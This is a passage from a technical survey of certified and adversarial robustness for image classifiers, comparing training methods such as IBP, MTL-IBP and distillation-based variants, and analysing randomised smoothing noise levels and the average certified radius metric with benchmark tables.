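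Noisy training reverses only part of the shrinkage. It expands the decision regions of compact classes more than those of spread-out ones, and at high noise some regions expand into others. At $\sigma=0.5$, using ten noisy copies of each training image instead of one raised the weakest class's accuracy from 46% to 51%, but using fifty lowered it to zero.

Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, suggest controlling the network's weights as well. They study a classifier that takes a majority vote over predictions made under random changes to both the image and the weights. Their bound on its error and the radius within which that bound holds both depend on the spectral norm of each layer, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. Penalising large spectral norms could therefore improve both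 accuracy and robustness, though lowering an upper bound on error does not guarantee a lower error.

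## Controlled comparisons: the same network trained both ways

Published measurements of the accuracy loss are hard to compare because research groups use different networks, training schedules and verifiers. Mao and colleagues built their benchmark to remove these differences. They trained one network with eight methods, tuned each one's settings, and gave the verifier the same time per image throughout. With the network fixed, the drop in clean accuracy from standard to adversarial training estimates the accuracy lost by making the network robust, and the further drop from adversarial to certified training estimates the additional accuracy lost by making that robustness provable.

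### One network on three datasets

The network, CNN7, has seven convolutional and linear layers and over ten million parameters. The table covers four of the eight methods. PGD is the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, and EDAC is a later variant that adds a gradient step. IBP trains on the interval bound alone, while MTL-IBP mixes that bound with the PGD loss. Each cell gives clean, certified and empirical robust accuracy in per cent, and all radii use the l-infinity norm.

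| Dataset, radius | Standard model (clean) | PGD | EDAC | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50 | 99.47 / ≈0 / 98.97 | 99.58 / ≈0 / 98.95 | 98.87 / 98.26 / 98.27 | 99.18 / 98.37 / 98.44 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50 | 99.43 / ≈0 / 93.83 | 99.51 / ≈0 / 95.02 | 98.54 / 93.80 / 94.30 | 98.74 / 93.90 / 94.55 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27 | 88.67 / ≈0 / 72.41 | 89.18 / ≈0 / 72.42 | 67.49 / 55.99 / 56.10 | 78.82 / 64.41 / 67.69 |
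| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27 | 78.71 / ≈0 / 35.93 | 78.95 / ≈0 / 42.48 | 48.51 / 35.28 / 35.48 | 54.28 / 35.41 / 36.02 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96 | 46.78 / ≈0 / 33.16 | 46.79 / ≈0 / 33.16 | 26.77 / 19.82 / 19.84 | 35.97 / 27.73 / 28.49 |

Subtracting the clean accuracies gives the two costs, in percentage points:

| Dataset, radius | Robustness (standard to PGD) | Provability (PGD to MTL-IBP) | Provability (PGD to IBP) |
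|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2.60 | 9.85 | 21.18 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.56 | 24.43 | 30.20 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 1.18 | 10.81 | 20.01 |

On MNIST, requiring robustness and provability together lowers accuracy by less than one point. On CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, provability lowers accuracy much more than robustness does. Even with MTL-IBP, it accounts for about four fifths of the total drop on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, two thirds at 8/255, and nine tenths on TinyImageNet.

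These gaps are far larger than the variation between training runs. Across three runs on CIFAR-10, the clean accuracy of IBP and MTL-IBP had a standard deviation of at most 0.72 points. Their certified accuracies at 8/255 were close, averaging 34.99% for IBP and 35.23% for MTL-IBP, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.18 points. MTL-IBP's clear advantage at that radius is therefore in clean accuracy.

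How the loss of clean accuracy splits between robustness and provability depends on the quality of the adversarial training. Melis and colleagues trained the same network with PGD at 8/255 on a different schedule, for 30 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of the benchmark's 240. Clean accuracy fell from 78.71% to 76.14%, but accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 35.93% to 42.55%. With this network as the reference, robustness lowers clean accuracy by 15.1 points and provability lowers it by a further 21.9. The comparison also shows that certified training at 8/255 reduces empirical robustness, though the first table might suggest otherwise. MTL-IBP's 36.02% matches the weaker PGD network but is 6.5 points below the stronger one.

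Tuning also affects certified training. Mao and colleagues chose settings for the highest certified accuracy and gave clean accuracy lower priority, so accepting fewer certificates can reduce the drop in clean accuracy, as sweeps of the IBP weight confirm. Careful tuning also narrowed the differences between certified methods. On MNIST at 0.3, the share of images without a certificate was 8% higher for IBP than for the best recent method in previously published figures, but 2.5% higher when both were tuned equally well.

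### What "about 0" certified means

The entries of "≈0" for the adversarially trained networks mean that the verifier completed no proofs, not that the networks failed a robustness test. Mao and colleagues ran the verifier on the first ten test images for each of these networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The PGD network at 2/255 resists AutoAttack on 72.41% of test images, so its true robust accuracy could lie almost anywhere between zero and that figure. For the MTL-IBP network at the same radius, proofs and attacks narrow the range to between 64.41% and 67.69%.

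Ten images are also a small sample. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* ran a verifier on 500 images for each of its own adversarially trained CNN7 networks, with up to 600 seconds per image. The verifier certified 1.2% of images on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and none at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet at 1/255. Even at a certified accuracy of 17.4%, there is about a 15% chance that none of ten random images would be certified. "About 0" is therefore fair for CIFAR-10 but may be too low for TinyImageNet.

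The proofs take so long because a complete verifier can have to bound up to $2^k$ cases, where $k$ is the number of unstable ReLU units. A unit is unstable at an image if it is on for some points in the ball and off for others. The verifier first computes approximate bounds, and if they are inconclusive, it splits an unstable unit into its "on" and "off" cases and bounds each separately.

Certified accuracy therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network. Using interval bounds alone, Mao and colleagues certified 0.62% of images for the MTL-IBP network at 2/255, compared with 64.41% when the verifier could also split cases. For the network trained purely with IBP, the figures were 54.22% and 55.99%. Training networks like the MTL-IBP one became worthwhile only once verifiers were strong enough to certify them.

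### Training between the attack and the bound

PGD underestimates the worst-case loss and IBP overestimates it, often enormously. Three methods in the benchmark aim for something in between.

SABR first runs a PGD attack to find an adversarial point in the ball, then draws a small box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around that point, moving the centre inward if necessary to keep the box inside the ball. IBP then bounds the network's outputs over this box only. At $\lambda=0$ the box is a single attacked image and the method reduces to adversarial training, while at $\lambda=1$ the box is the whole ball and the method is IBP.

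TAPS instead splits the network in two. It uses interval bounds to propagate the perturbation ball through the early layers, then runs a PGD attack that searches the resulting box for the input to the later layers that maximizes the loss. The first part overestimates the worst-case loss and the second underestimates it, so the errors partly cancel.

MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the two losses, and even a small weight on the IBP loss can have a large effect because that loss is often huge. Suppose there are two labels, the correct one leads by 3 points on the attacked image, and the IBP bound guarantees only that it trails by no more than 20. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.05 for the attack and 20 for the bound. With a weight of 0.01 on IBP, the average is 0.25, and four fifths of it comes from the bound. CC-IBP, a related method, averages the leads before computing the loss. In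 the same example, the averaged lead is $0.99\times3-0.01\times20=2.77$, which gives a loss of only 0.06.

The tuned settings show how the best compromise changes with the radius on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Setting | At 2/255 | At 8/255 | Clean / certified at 2/255 | Clean / certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | Box size $\lambda$ | 0.1 | 0.7 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 |
| TAPS | ReLU layers left to PGD | 5 | 1 | 74.44 / 61.27 | 49.96 / 35.25 |
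| MTL-IBP | Weight on IBP | 0.01 | 0.5 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 |

At the small radius, all three stay close to adversarial training and gain 7 to 11 points of clean accuracy over IBP. At the large radius, they need much more of the interval bound to produce networks that the verifier can handle, and the gain shrinks to between 1 and 6 points.

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023) argue in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* that the exact formula for the loss matters less than being able to adjust it between the attack loss and the bound on the worst-case loss. They call a loss expressive if raising a single setting $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 increases it continuously from the attack loss to the bound. SABR, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP all meet this definition. In their experiments, a closer approximation of the true worst-case loss did not necessarily give a better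 trade-off. A plausible reason is that training has to make the network simple enough to verify as well as robust, and even a perfect estimate of the worst case would not reward that simplicity.

### Why tighter bounds train worse networks

Training with tighter bounds than IBP's loose boxes generally gives worse networks. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* by training the same small convolutional network on MNIST at radius 0.3 with five bounding methods. To measure tightness, they applied each method to one normally trained network and took the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so a higher number means tighter bounds.

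| Bounding method | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training with it |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP, the loosest method, won here and in five of the six combinations of network and dataset tested. In principle this should not happen, because hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network and so certifies every image that IBP certifies. hBox therefore does at least as well as IBP on the best network for IBP, which means the best network for hBox is at least as good. The problem must be in how training searches for that network.

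Jovanović and colleagues identify two obstacles to the search. One is discontinuity, which they illustrate with a network that has a single adjustable parameter $w$ and an input $x$ between $-1$ and $1$. Two hidden units both compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+w)$, and the output is their difference, so it is always zero.

1. While $w$ is between $-1$ and $1$, each unit may be on or off. hBox treats them as unrelated numbers between 0 and $1+w$, so its lower bound on the output is $-(1+w)$.
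2. As $w$ rises towards 1, this bound falls towards $-2$.
3. Once $w$ reaches 1, both units are always on. hBox then keeps track of their formulas, sees that they cancel, and gives the exact answer, 0.

Training is meant to raise the lower bound. Just below $w=1$, following the gradient reduces $w$, although a slight increase would lift the bound from nearly $-2$ to 0. IBP gives the same bound as hBox below $w=1$ and stays at $-2$ above it, which is worse but avoids the jump. Like hBox's bound, CROWN's has jumps, because CROWN switches between two ways of bounding a ReLU from below.

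The other obstacle is the bounds' sensitivity to changes in the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by $\delta$, IBP's bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and DeepZ bound an unstable ReLU with a sloping line whose slope is a ratio of earlier bounds, and these ratios compound from layer to layer. The final bound is therefore a ratio of polynomials in $\delta$, whose degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case for a network with three weight layers of 100 units. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. DeepZ's bounds have no jumps, so sensitivity has been proposed as the reason for its poor results.

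The explanation fits the pattern of results but does not measure how much each obstacle contributes. Attempts to repair one property usually damaged another, and none of the modified methods beat IBP. Mixed schemes such as CROWN-IBP can do better. One version uses interval bounds inside the network and a tighter bound at the output. In the benchmark of Mao and colleagues, it reached 57.11% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 55.99% for IBP. At 8/255 it did worse than IBP, with 32.59% against 35.28%.

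The paradox is mildly encouraging because at least some of the accuracy lost to certified training comes from the difficulty of optimising, and better training could in principle recover it.

### What certified training does to the network

Mao and colleagues also measured how the training methods change the network. For one measure, propagation tightness, they treated the network as linear near the image and divided the width of the smallest possible box around its output by the width of the box IBP computes. A value near 1 means IBP's bounds are almost exact.

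High tightness is a sign of strong restrictions on a network's weights, as a two-layer example shows. Suppose the first layer computes $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, and the second adds them to get $2x_1$. If each input can vary by 1 either way, the output can vary by 2, but IBP gives a bound of 4 because it doesn't account for the cancellation of $x_2$. The tightness is therefore 0.5. A tightness of 1 would require the network to avoid weights that cancel across layers, which restricts the functions it can compute.

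At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, certified accuracy rose steadily as propagation tightness fell, and the best networks had tightness close to zero. These were the least restricted networks that a strong verifier could still handle. At the larger radii, tightness was much higher for all methods and the relationship no longer held, since networks with similar tightness had quite different certified accuracies. Loosening the restrictions helps at 2/255 but may hurt at 8/255, which fits the larger IBP weights that tuning selected there.

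Certified training also leaves few unstable units. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, an average of 0.97% to 1.26% of units were unstable in the IBP network and 1.53% to 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network. The lower figure in each range comes from sampling points in the ball and the upper figure from interval bounds. MTL-IBP's clean accuracy is 11 points higher than IBP's, but its network has more unstable units and is harder to verify, though still far easier than an adversarially trained one.

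A network can avoid unstable units by switching them off permanently, which wastes capacity. The benchmark therefore measures the share of units that an ordinary image activates, which in standard networks is 42.99% on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10. More accurate certified networks did not always keep more units active. On MNIST at radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP switched off more units than IBP but were more accurate. At the harder radius of 0.3, they kept more units active than at 0.1, while IBP did not. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training also kept more units active at the larger radius, but none of the certified methods did. Unused capacity may therefore explain some of the large drop in accuracy at 8/255. This evidence is only correlational, since the comparison did not test whether forcing the units back on would restore accuracy.

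### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certified ones, so two methods from 2026 use them as teachers in distillation, where a "student" network learns to imitate an already trained "teacher". Teacher and student are both CNN7 networks.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, keeps the IBP part of MTL-IBP and replaces the PGD part with imitation:

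$$L=(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\alpha L_{\text{IBP}} .$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they agree. The student receives the attacked image $x_{\text{adv}}$ and is trained to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the clean image $x$. Ordinary adversarial training always rewards a larger score lead for the correct label, whereas imitation has a finite target. If the teacher assigns 0.90 to cat and 0.05 to dog, the student's cat score should exceed its dog score by exactly $\ln 18$, or about 2.9.

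The table shows accuracies in per cent for each teacher and its student.

| Dataset, radius | Clean | Under AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.47 → 99.25 | 98.97 → 98.55 | ≈0 → 98.53 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 → 98.85 | 93.83 → 94.64 | ≈0 → 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 → 79.21 | 72.41 → 68.39 | ≈0 → 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 → 53.69 | 41.99 → 36.69 | ≈0 → 35.84 |
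| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 → 40.06 | 33.16 → 31.14 | ≈0 → 28.19 |

In the benchmark, AD-CERT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.67 points higher than MTL-IBP's at 2/255 and 0.43 points higher at 8/255. Its clean accuracy is 0.39 points higher at 2/255 but 0.59 points lower at 8/255. The largest gain in clean accuracy is on TinyImageNet, from 35.97% with MTL-IBP to 40.06% with AD-CERT.

The teacher at 8/255 is an EDAC network trained for only 30 epochs. Melis and colleagues also tried the benchmark's EDAC network as a teacher, which was trained for 240 epochs and has a clean accuracy of 78.95%. Its student reached 53.49% clean and 35.60% certified accuracy, almost the same as with the 30-epoch teacher. More accurate teachers did not produce more accurate students. Across four teachers with clean accuracies from 73.55% to 78.95%, the students' clean accuracies all fell between 53.17%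 and 53.90%.

The student network can nearly match its teacher's clean accuracy. When Melis and colleagues removed the IBP term, the student of the 78.95% teacher reached 77.08% clean accuracy and 41.64% under AutoAttack. With the IBP term, clean accuracy was 23.6 points lower. At 2/255, clean accuracy was 88.64% without the term and 79.21% with it, a difference of 9.4 points. These differences are close to the accuracy losses from provability calculated from the benchmark, 24.4 and 9.9 points. This is good evidence that the requirement for tight interval bounds causes most of the drop.

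CC-DIST, the method of *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, imitates the teacher one step earlier. It compares features, the numbers that enter the last layer, and adds the comparison to the CC-IBP loss. For each feature $i$ it takes a range $[l_i,u_i]$ that lies between the student's value on the attacked image and the full interval bound, and penalises the end farther from the teacher's clean value $t_i$:

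$$R=\sum_i \max\{(l_i-t_i)^2,\,(u_i-t_i)^2\}.$$

Averaged over six runs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, this raised CC-IBP's clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% and its certified accuracy from 63.51% to 64.43%. On TinyImageNet the gains were 2.6 and 1.2 points. At 8/255, clean accuracy rose by one point and certified accuracy barely changed. Replacing the robust teacher with a standard model at 2/255 left one student's clean accuracy nearly the same, at 81.48%, but lowered its certified accuracy from 64.60% to 62.52%.

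The published comparisons do not settle whether AD-CERT or CC-DIST is better. Melis and colleagues ran both at 2/255 with the same teacher and settings. AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy, 65.20% against 59.80%, while CC-DIST had higher clean accuracy, 81.04% against 79.21%. But the settings were those chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-DIST's own paper reports almost five points more certified accuracy for CC-DIST than Melis and colleagues measured.

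Small improvements deserve some suspicion for another reason. The CC-DIST paper acknowledges that it tuned settings on the same images it used for evaluation, and that earlier work in the field, including the benchmark, did the same. This can inflate a lead of half a point, but it cannot account for a gap of 10 or 24 points.

### What one small network can and cannot show

Because the network is held fixed, it is reasonable to attribute the large differences to training, but the measured accuracy losses may not hold for other networks. CNN7's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10, 91.27%, is several points below what larger networks achieve, so both losses are measured from a low baseline.

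The choice of network also favours certified training. Mao and colleagues used CNN7 because earlier work had found that it gave the best certified results, but other designs suit adversarial training better. In the CC-DIST paper, an adversarially trained PreActResNet18, a deeper network with shortcut connections, reached 50.90% clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, compared with 47.18% for CNN7. With certified training on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the same deeper design reached only 74.01% clean accuracy in that paper, compared with 81.55% for CNN7, though it received little tuning. If each method used the network that suits it best, the accuracy given up for provability would probably be larger than the benchmark suggests.

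This is hard to check because verification is slow and complete verifiers don't support every network. Certifying the MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took Mao and colleagues about three days on one GPU, and a larger network could take much longer. The complete verifier used in the CC-DIST paper did not support the deeper network, so that network's certified accuracy of 53.63% comes from a faster, weaker verifier and may be too low.

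Experiments on a ReLU network also cannot separate the accuracy lost by requiring provable robustness in general from the accuracy lost by using interval bounds to prove it for ReLU networks. The distinction matters at 8/255 because SortNet, a network built from distance functions, has a higher certified accuracy there than any of these CNN7 models.

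## Radius sweeps: what happens to clean accuracy as the radius grows

The controlled comparisons covered at most two radii per dataset, too few to show how clean accuracy changes as the radius grows. Other researchers have run finer sweeps, mostly on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy falls in nearly all of them, at a rate that depends on the dataset and method. The sweeps are easy to misread because "increasing the radius" can mean three things.

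### Three ways to increase the radius

When a finished model is tested at a larger radius, fewer images pass the test, but clean accuracy stays the same because the model has not changed. One smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained has a clean accuracy of 66%, and its certified accuracy falls from 43% at an l2 radius of 0.5 to 22% at 1.0 and 8% at 1.5. These figures all describe a single model, so they can't show how much clean accuracy one would lose by training for more robustness.

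One can instead train a new model to withstand a larger ε. The new model has different weights, and usually a lower clean accuracy.

With randomised smoothing, one can also raise the noise level σ. This changes the smoothed classifier even if the network stays the same, because the classifier returns the network's most common label over noisy copies of the input, and those copies are now noisier. Researchers usually raise the training noise to match, since a network trained only on clean images may mislabel very noisy ones. Most noise sweeps therefore change both the network and the noise added at prediction time.

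### Adversarial training at larger radii

*SORA* (2026) compares four fast adversarial training methods, including its own, on CIFAR-10 at four training radii. Each cell gives clean accuracy and accuracy under ten-step PGD, both in per cent. The attack radius appears to match the training radius.

| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
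| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 43.3 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |

With N-FGSM, each additional 4/255 of radius lowers clean accuracy by 8 to 10 points, with no sign of levelling off. SORA loses less clean accuracy at the largest radius, where its clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher than N-FGSM's and its robust accuracy is 2 points lower.

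At 16/255, ATAS still has 83.9% clean accuracy but almost no robustness. This is catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the weak attack used in training but not stronger ones. MultiGrad's clean accuracy rises slightly between 12/255 and 16/255, while its robust accuracy drops to zero. Clean accuracy that hardly falls as the training radius grows is therefore a warning sign unless robust accuracy also holds up.

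Some researchers train at a larger radius than they test at, hoping for a safety margin. *Make Some Noise* (2022) raised the training radius of several fast methods to 12/255 and 16/255 but still tested them at 8/255. GradAlign's robust accuracy rose the most, from 48.1% to 50.6% under a 50-step attack with ten starting points, but its clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.3%. RS-FGSM's robust accuracy fell from 46.1% to zero when the training radius rose from 8/255 to 12/255.

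*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) trained models at radii of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 brightness steps and attacked them all at 8. The model trained at 4 was the most robust, so even the test radius was too large for training. The best training radius evidently depends on the method, but training well above the test radius at best gains a little robustness for a large loss of clean accuracy.

### Certified training: the radius and the IBP weight

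Clean accuracy falls faster with the radius when the network must also be provably robust. On CIFAR-10, raising the radius from 2/255 to 8/255 lowers clean accuracy by 10 points for PGD training, 19 for IBP and 26 for AD-CERT. SortNet, the network built from distance functions, loses only 13 points, from 67.7% to 54.8%, in the figures that Melis and colleagues compiled. It is 11 points below AD-CERT at 2/255 and a point above it at 8/255. On MNIST, raising the radius from 0.1 to 0.3 lowers the clean accuracy of both SortNet and AD-CERT by about half a point.

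Melis and colleagues fixed the radius at 1/255 and varied the weight on the interval bound instead, training AD-CERT on TinyImageNet with eight weights between 0.05 and 0.0005. As the weight fell, accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then collapsed.

The peak arises because a certified image needs both a correct answer and a completed proof. At heavy weights, the network makes so many mistakes that reducing the weight gains more correct answers than it loses proofs. Below the peak, the network becomes more accurate but too complicated for the verifier, and certified accuracy collapses. Clean and certified accuracy therefore conflict only below the peak. Above it, reducing the weight improves both, which is why networks trained on the interval bound alone do so badly. Melis and colleagues note that earlier sweeps of similar methods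 had the same shape. Since the collapse depends on what the verifier can prove, a stronger verifier should move the peak towards lighter weights and higher clean accuracy.

### The arithmetic of smoothing noise

By the smoothing formula $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, a vote share $p$ of 0.9 at $\sigma=0.25$ certifies a radius of 0.32. Solving for $p$ gives the share that a radius $r$ requires:

$$p=\Phi(r/\sigma).$$

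The same radius of 0.32 requires a share of 0.74 at $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.63 at $\sigma=1$. The table lists the required share for other radii.

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 59.9% |
| 0.5 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 69.1% |
| 1.0 | out of reach | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 2.0 | out of reach | out of reach | 97.7% |

"Out of reach" refers to the sampling ceiling of about $3.8\sigma$ for 100,000 votes, which is 0.95 at $\sigma=0.25$. The ceiling is $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$ for $n$ votes and a permitted chance of error $\alpha$. Ten thousand votes give $3.2\sigma$ and a million give $4.3\sigma$, so adding votes raises the ceiling very slowly. Certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at the ceiling, even if the classifier is robust well beyond it.

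The ceiling can matter a good deal when each vote takes a lot of compute. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, smoothed language models that classify network traffic. Each vote required running the model, so Li used only 200 votes per input, which puts the ceiling at $1.83\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.25$ the ceiling is 0.46, and the lowest median radius Li reports is 0.45, so sampling probably limited the certificates there more than the model did.

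More noise lowers the share of votes needed to certify a given radius, but it also lowers the share that the correct label gets. Suppose an image's correct label gets 95% of the votes at $\sigma=0.25$, 80% at 0.5 and 60% at 1. The certified radii are 0.41, 0.42 and 0.25, so the radius barely changes when the noise first doubles, then shrinks when it doubles again. Mohapatra and colleagues found the same rise and fall in their analysis of shrinking decision regions.

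The formula also ignores which other labels get votes. The full theorem of Cohen and colleagues uses the runner-up's share $p_2$ as well:

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right).$$

In practice they replaced $p_2$ with $1-p$, because the remaining votes tended to go to a single label. This makes certification impossible when the top label has less than half the votes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that bounding the runner-up separately avoids this limit and helps most at high noise, where the votes are more spread out. At $\sigma=1$, vote shares of 45% and 20% would certify a radius of 0.36 instead of none, before any allowance for sampling error.

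### Noise sweeps on four datasets

Cohen and colleagues published the standard sweep in 2019, using a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10. The radius 0 column gives clean accuracy and the other columns give certified accuracy, all in per cent.

| σ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
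| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

A noise level of 1.0 is rarely worth using. It certifies more images than a noise level of 0.5 only at radii of 1.25 and above, and its clean accuracy is 19 points lower. Likewise, raising the noise level from 0.25 to 0.5 adds only one point of certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 and lowers clean accuracy by 11 points.

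On ImageNet they used a 50-layer network and 500 test images, so each figure has a standard error of up to about two points.

| σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 12 |

(A summary table in the same paper lists 0.5 as the best noise level for radius 2. That must be a slip, since the ceiling at that noise level is 1.9.)

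Raising the noise from 0.25 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 23 points on ImageNet and by 30 on CIFAR-10, although ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. Cohen and colleagues attribute the smaller drop on ImageNet to its larger images, which tolerate more noise. For example, averaging each 4 by 4 block of pixels cuts independent noise to a quarter and leaves a 224-pixel-wide image recognisable, but a 32-pixel image would lose most of its content.

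A recent repetition gives similar figures for CIFAR-10 and a very different picture for MNIST. Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, used single smoothed networks as a baseline for their ensembles:

| Dataset, radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 76 | 64 | 42 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 37 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 0 | 15 | 11 |
| MNIST, 0 | 97 | 96 | 87 |
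| MNIST, 0.5 | 93 | 92 | 71 |
| MNIST, 1.0 | 0 | 77 | 42 |

On MNIST, doubling the noise $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers clean accuracy by one point and raises certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from zero to 77%. On CIFAR-10, the same change lowers clean accuracy by 12 points and yields 15% certified accuracy at that radius. Raising the noise further to $\sigma=1$ on MNIST lowers both clean accuracy and certified accuracy at every radius up to 1.0. Clean accuracy is most sensitive to noise on TinyImageNet, where it falls from 38% to 28% as $\sigma$ rises from 0.125 to 0.25.

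Better training raises clean accuracy at every noise level, but accuracy still falls just as steeply as the noise increases. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, trained on four noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image at a time. Clean accuracy was 81.3%, 68.7% and 51.5% at the three noise levels, about 3 to 5 points above the 2019 figures, but it still fell about 30 points from the lowest level to the highest.

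### Why the average certified radius misleads

Researchers often reduce a model's whole curve to one number, the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. Sun and colleagues surveyed ten major-conference papers that used customised models and claimed the best results in the field. Eight reported this average, and seven based their claim on it alone.

One objection to average certified radius is that a useless classifier can score well on it. Suppose two labels are equally common and a classifier always predicts the first. It is right half the time, and because every vote agrees, its radius is always the largest that the number of votes allows. With $\sigma=1$ and 100,000 votes, its average certified radius is about 1.9. A classifier that gives the correct label 90% of the votes on every image can't exceed 1.28.

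The ranking also depends on the number of votes. With 100 votes, the sensible classifier scores 0.756 and the useless one 0.750. With 200, the useless classifier leads by 0.913 to 0.909. Adding votes shifts the result toward the useless classifier, even though more votes should make the comparison more reliable.

This happens because $\Phi^{-1}$ climbs steeply as $p$ approaches 1. Raising an image's vote share from 99% to 99.9% adds about as much to the average as raising another image's share from zero to 76%. Raising a share from 10% to 45% adds nothing, because the image still has no certificate. The average therefore favors very large radii on easy images over progress on hard ones.

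To test whether this bias explained recent progress, Sun and colleagues deliberately trained for easy images. Partway through training, they discarded images with low vote shares, sampled the rest more often the larger their certified radius, and searched for noise that still caused mistakes. On CIFAR-10 this gave a higher average than all six existing methods they compared, at every noise level:

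| σ | Ordinary noise training: clean accuracy | Average radius | Training on easy images: clean accuracy | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 0.486 | 76.6% | 0.564 |
| 0.50 | 68.7% | 0.562 | 59.3% | 0.760 |
| 1.00 | 51.5% | 0.534 | 42.0% | 0.844 |

Someone who chose from this table by average radius would pick the model with the lowest clean accuracy, 42%.

The newer training methods do certify more images at large radii. With noise of 1.0, training on easy images certifies 20.6% of CIFAR-10 at radius 2, compared with 6.0% for ordinary noise training. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise levels, or the distribution of vote shares when sampling budgets differ. The first measure suits a user who knows which radius matters, but it can hide a loss of clean accuracy because the best model at radius 2 may perform poorly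 at radius 0.

### Denoising before classification

Denoised smoothing passes each noisy copy of the input through a denoiser before classifying it. Since smoothing works with any classifier, the denoiser and classifier can be treated as a single classifier, and the certificate remains valid. The original classifier no longer needs training on noise, so it can be a large pretrained model. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues denoised the copies with a diffusion model, a network that learns to recover images from noise and is normally used to generate them.

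*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tests this system at several noise levels without retraining it. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 86.6% at $\sigma=0.25$, 73.5% at 0.5 and 48.0% at 1. Accuracy was about 10 points above the 2019 result at the lowest noise level, but only 1 point above it at the highest. It fell more steeply than for networks trained on noise, probably because a denoiser can't restore detail that the noise has destroyed.

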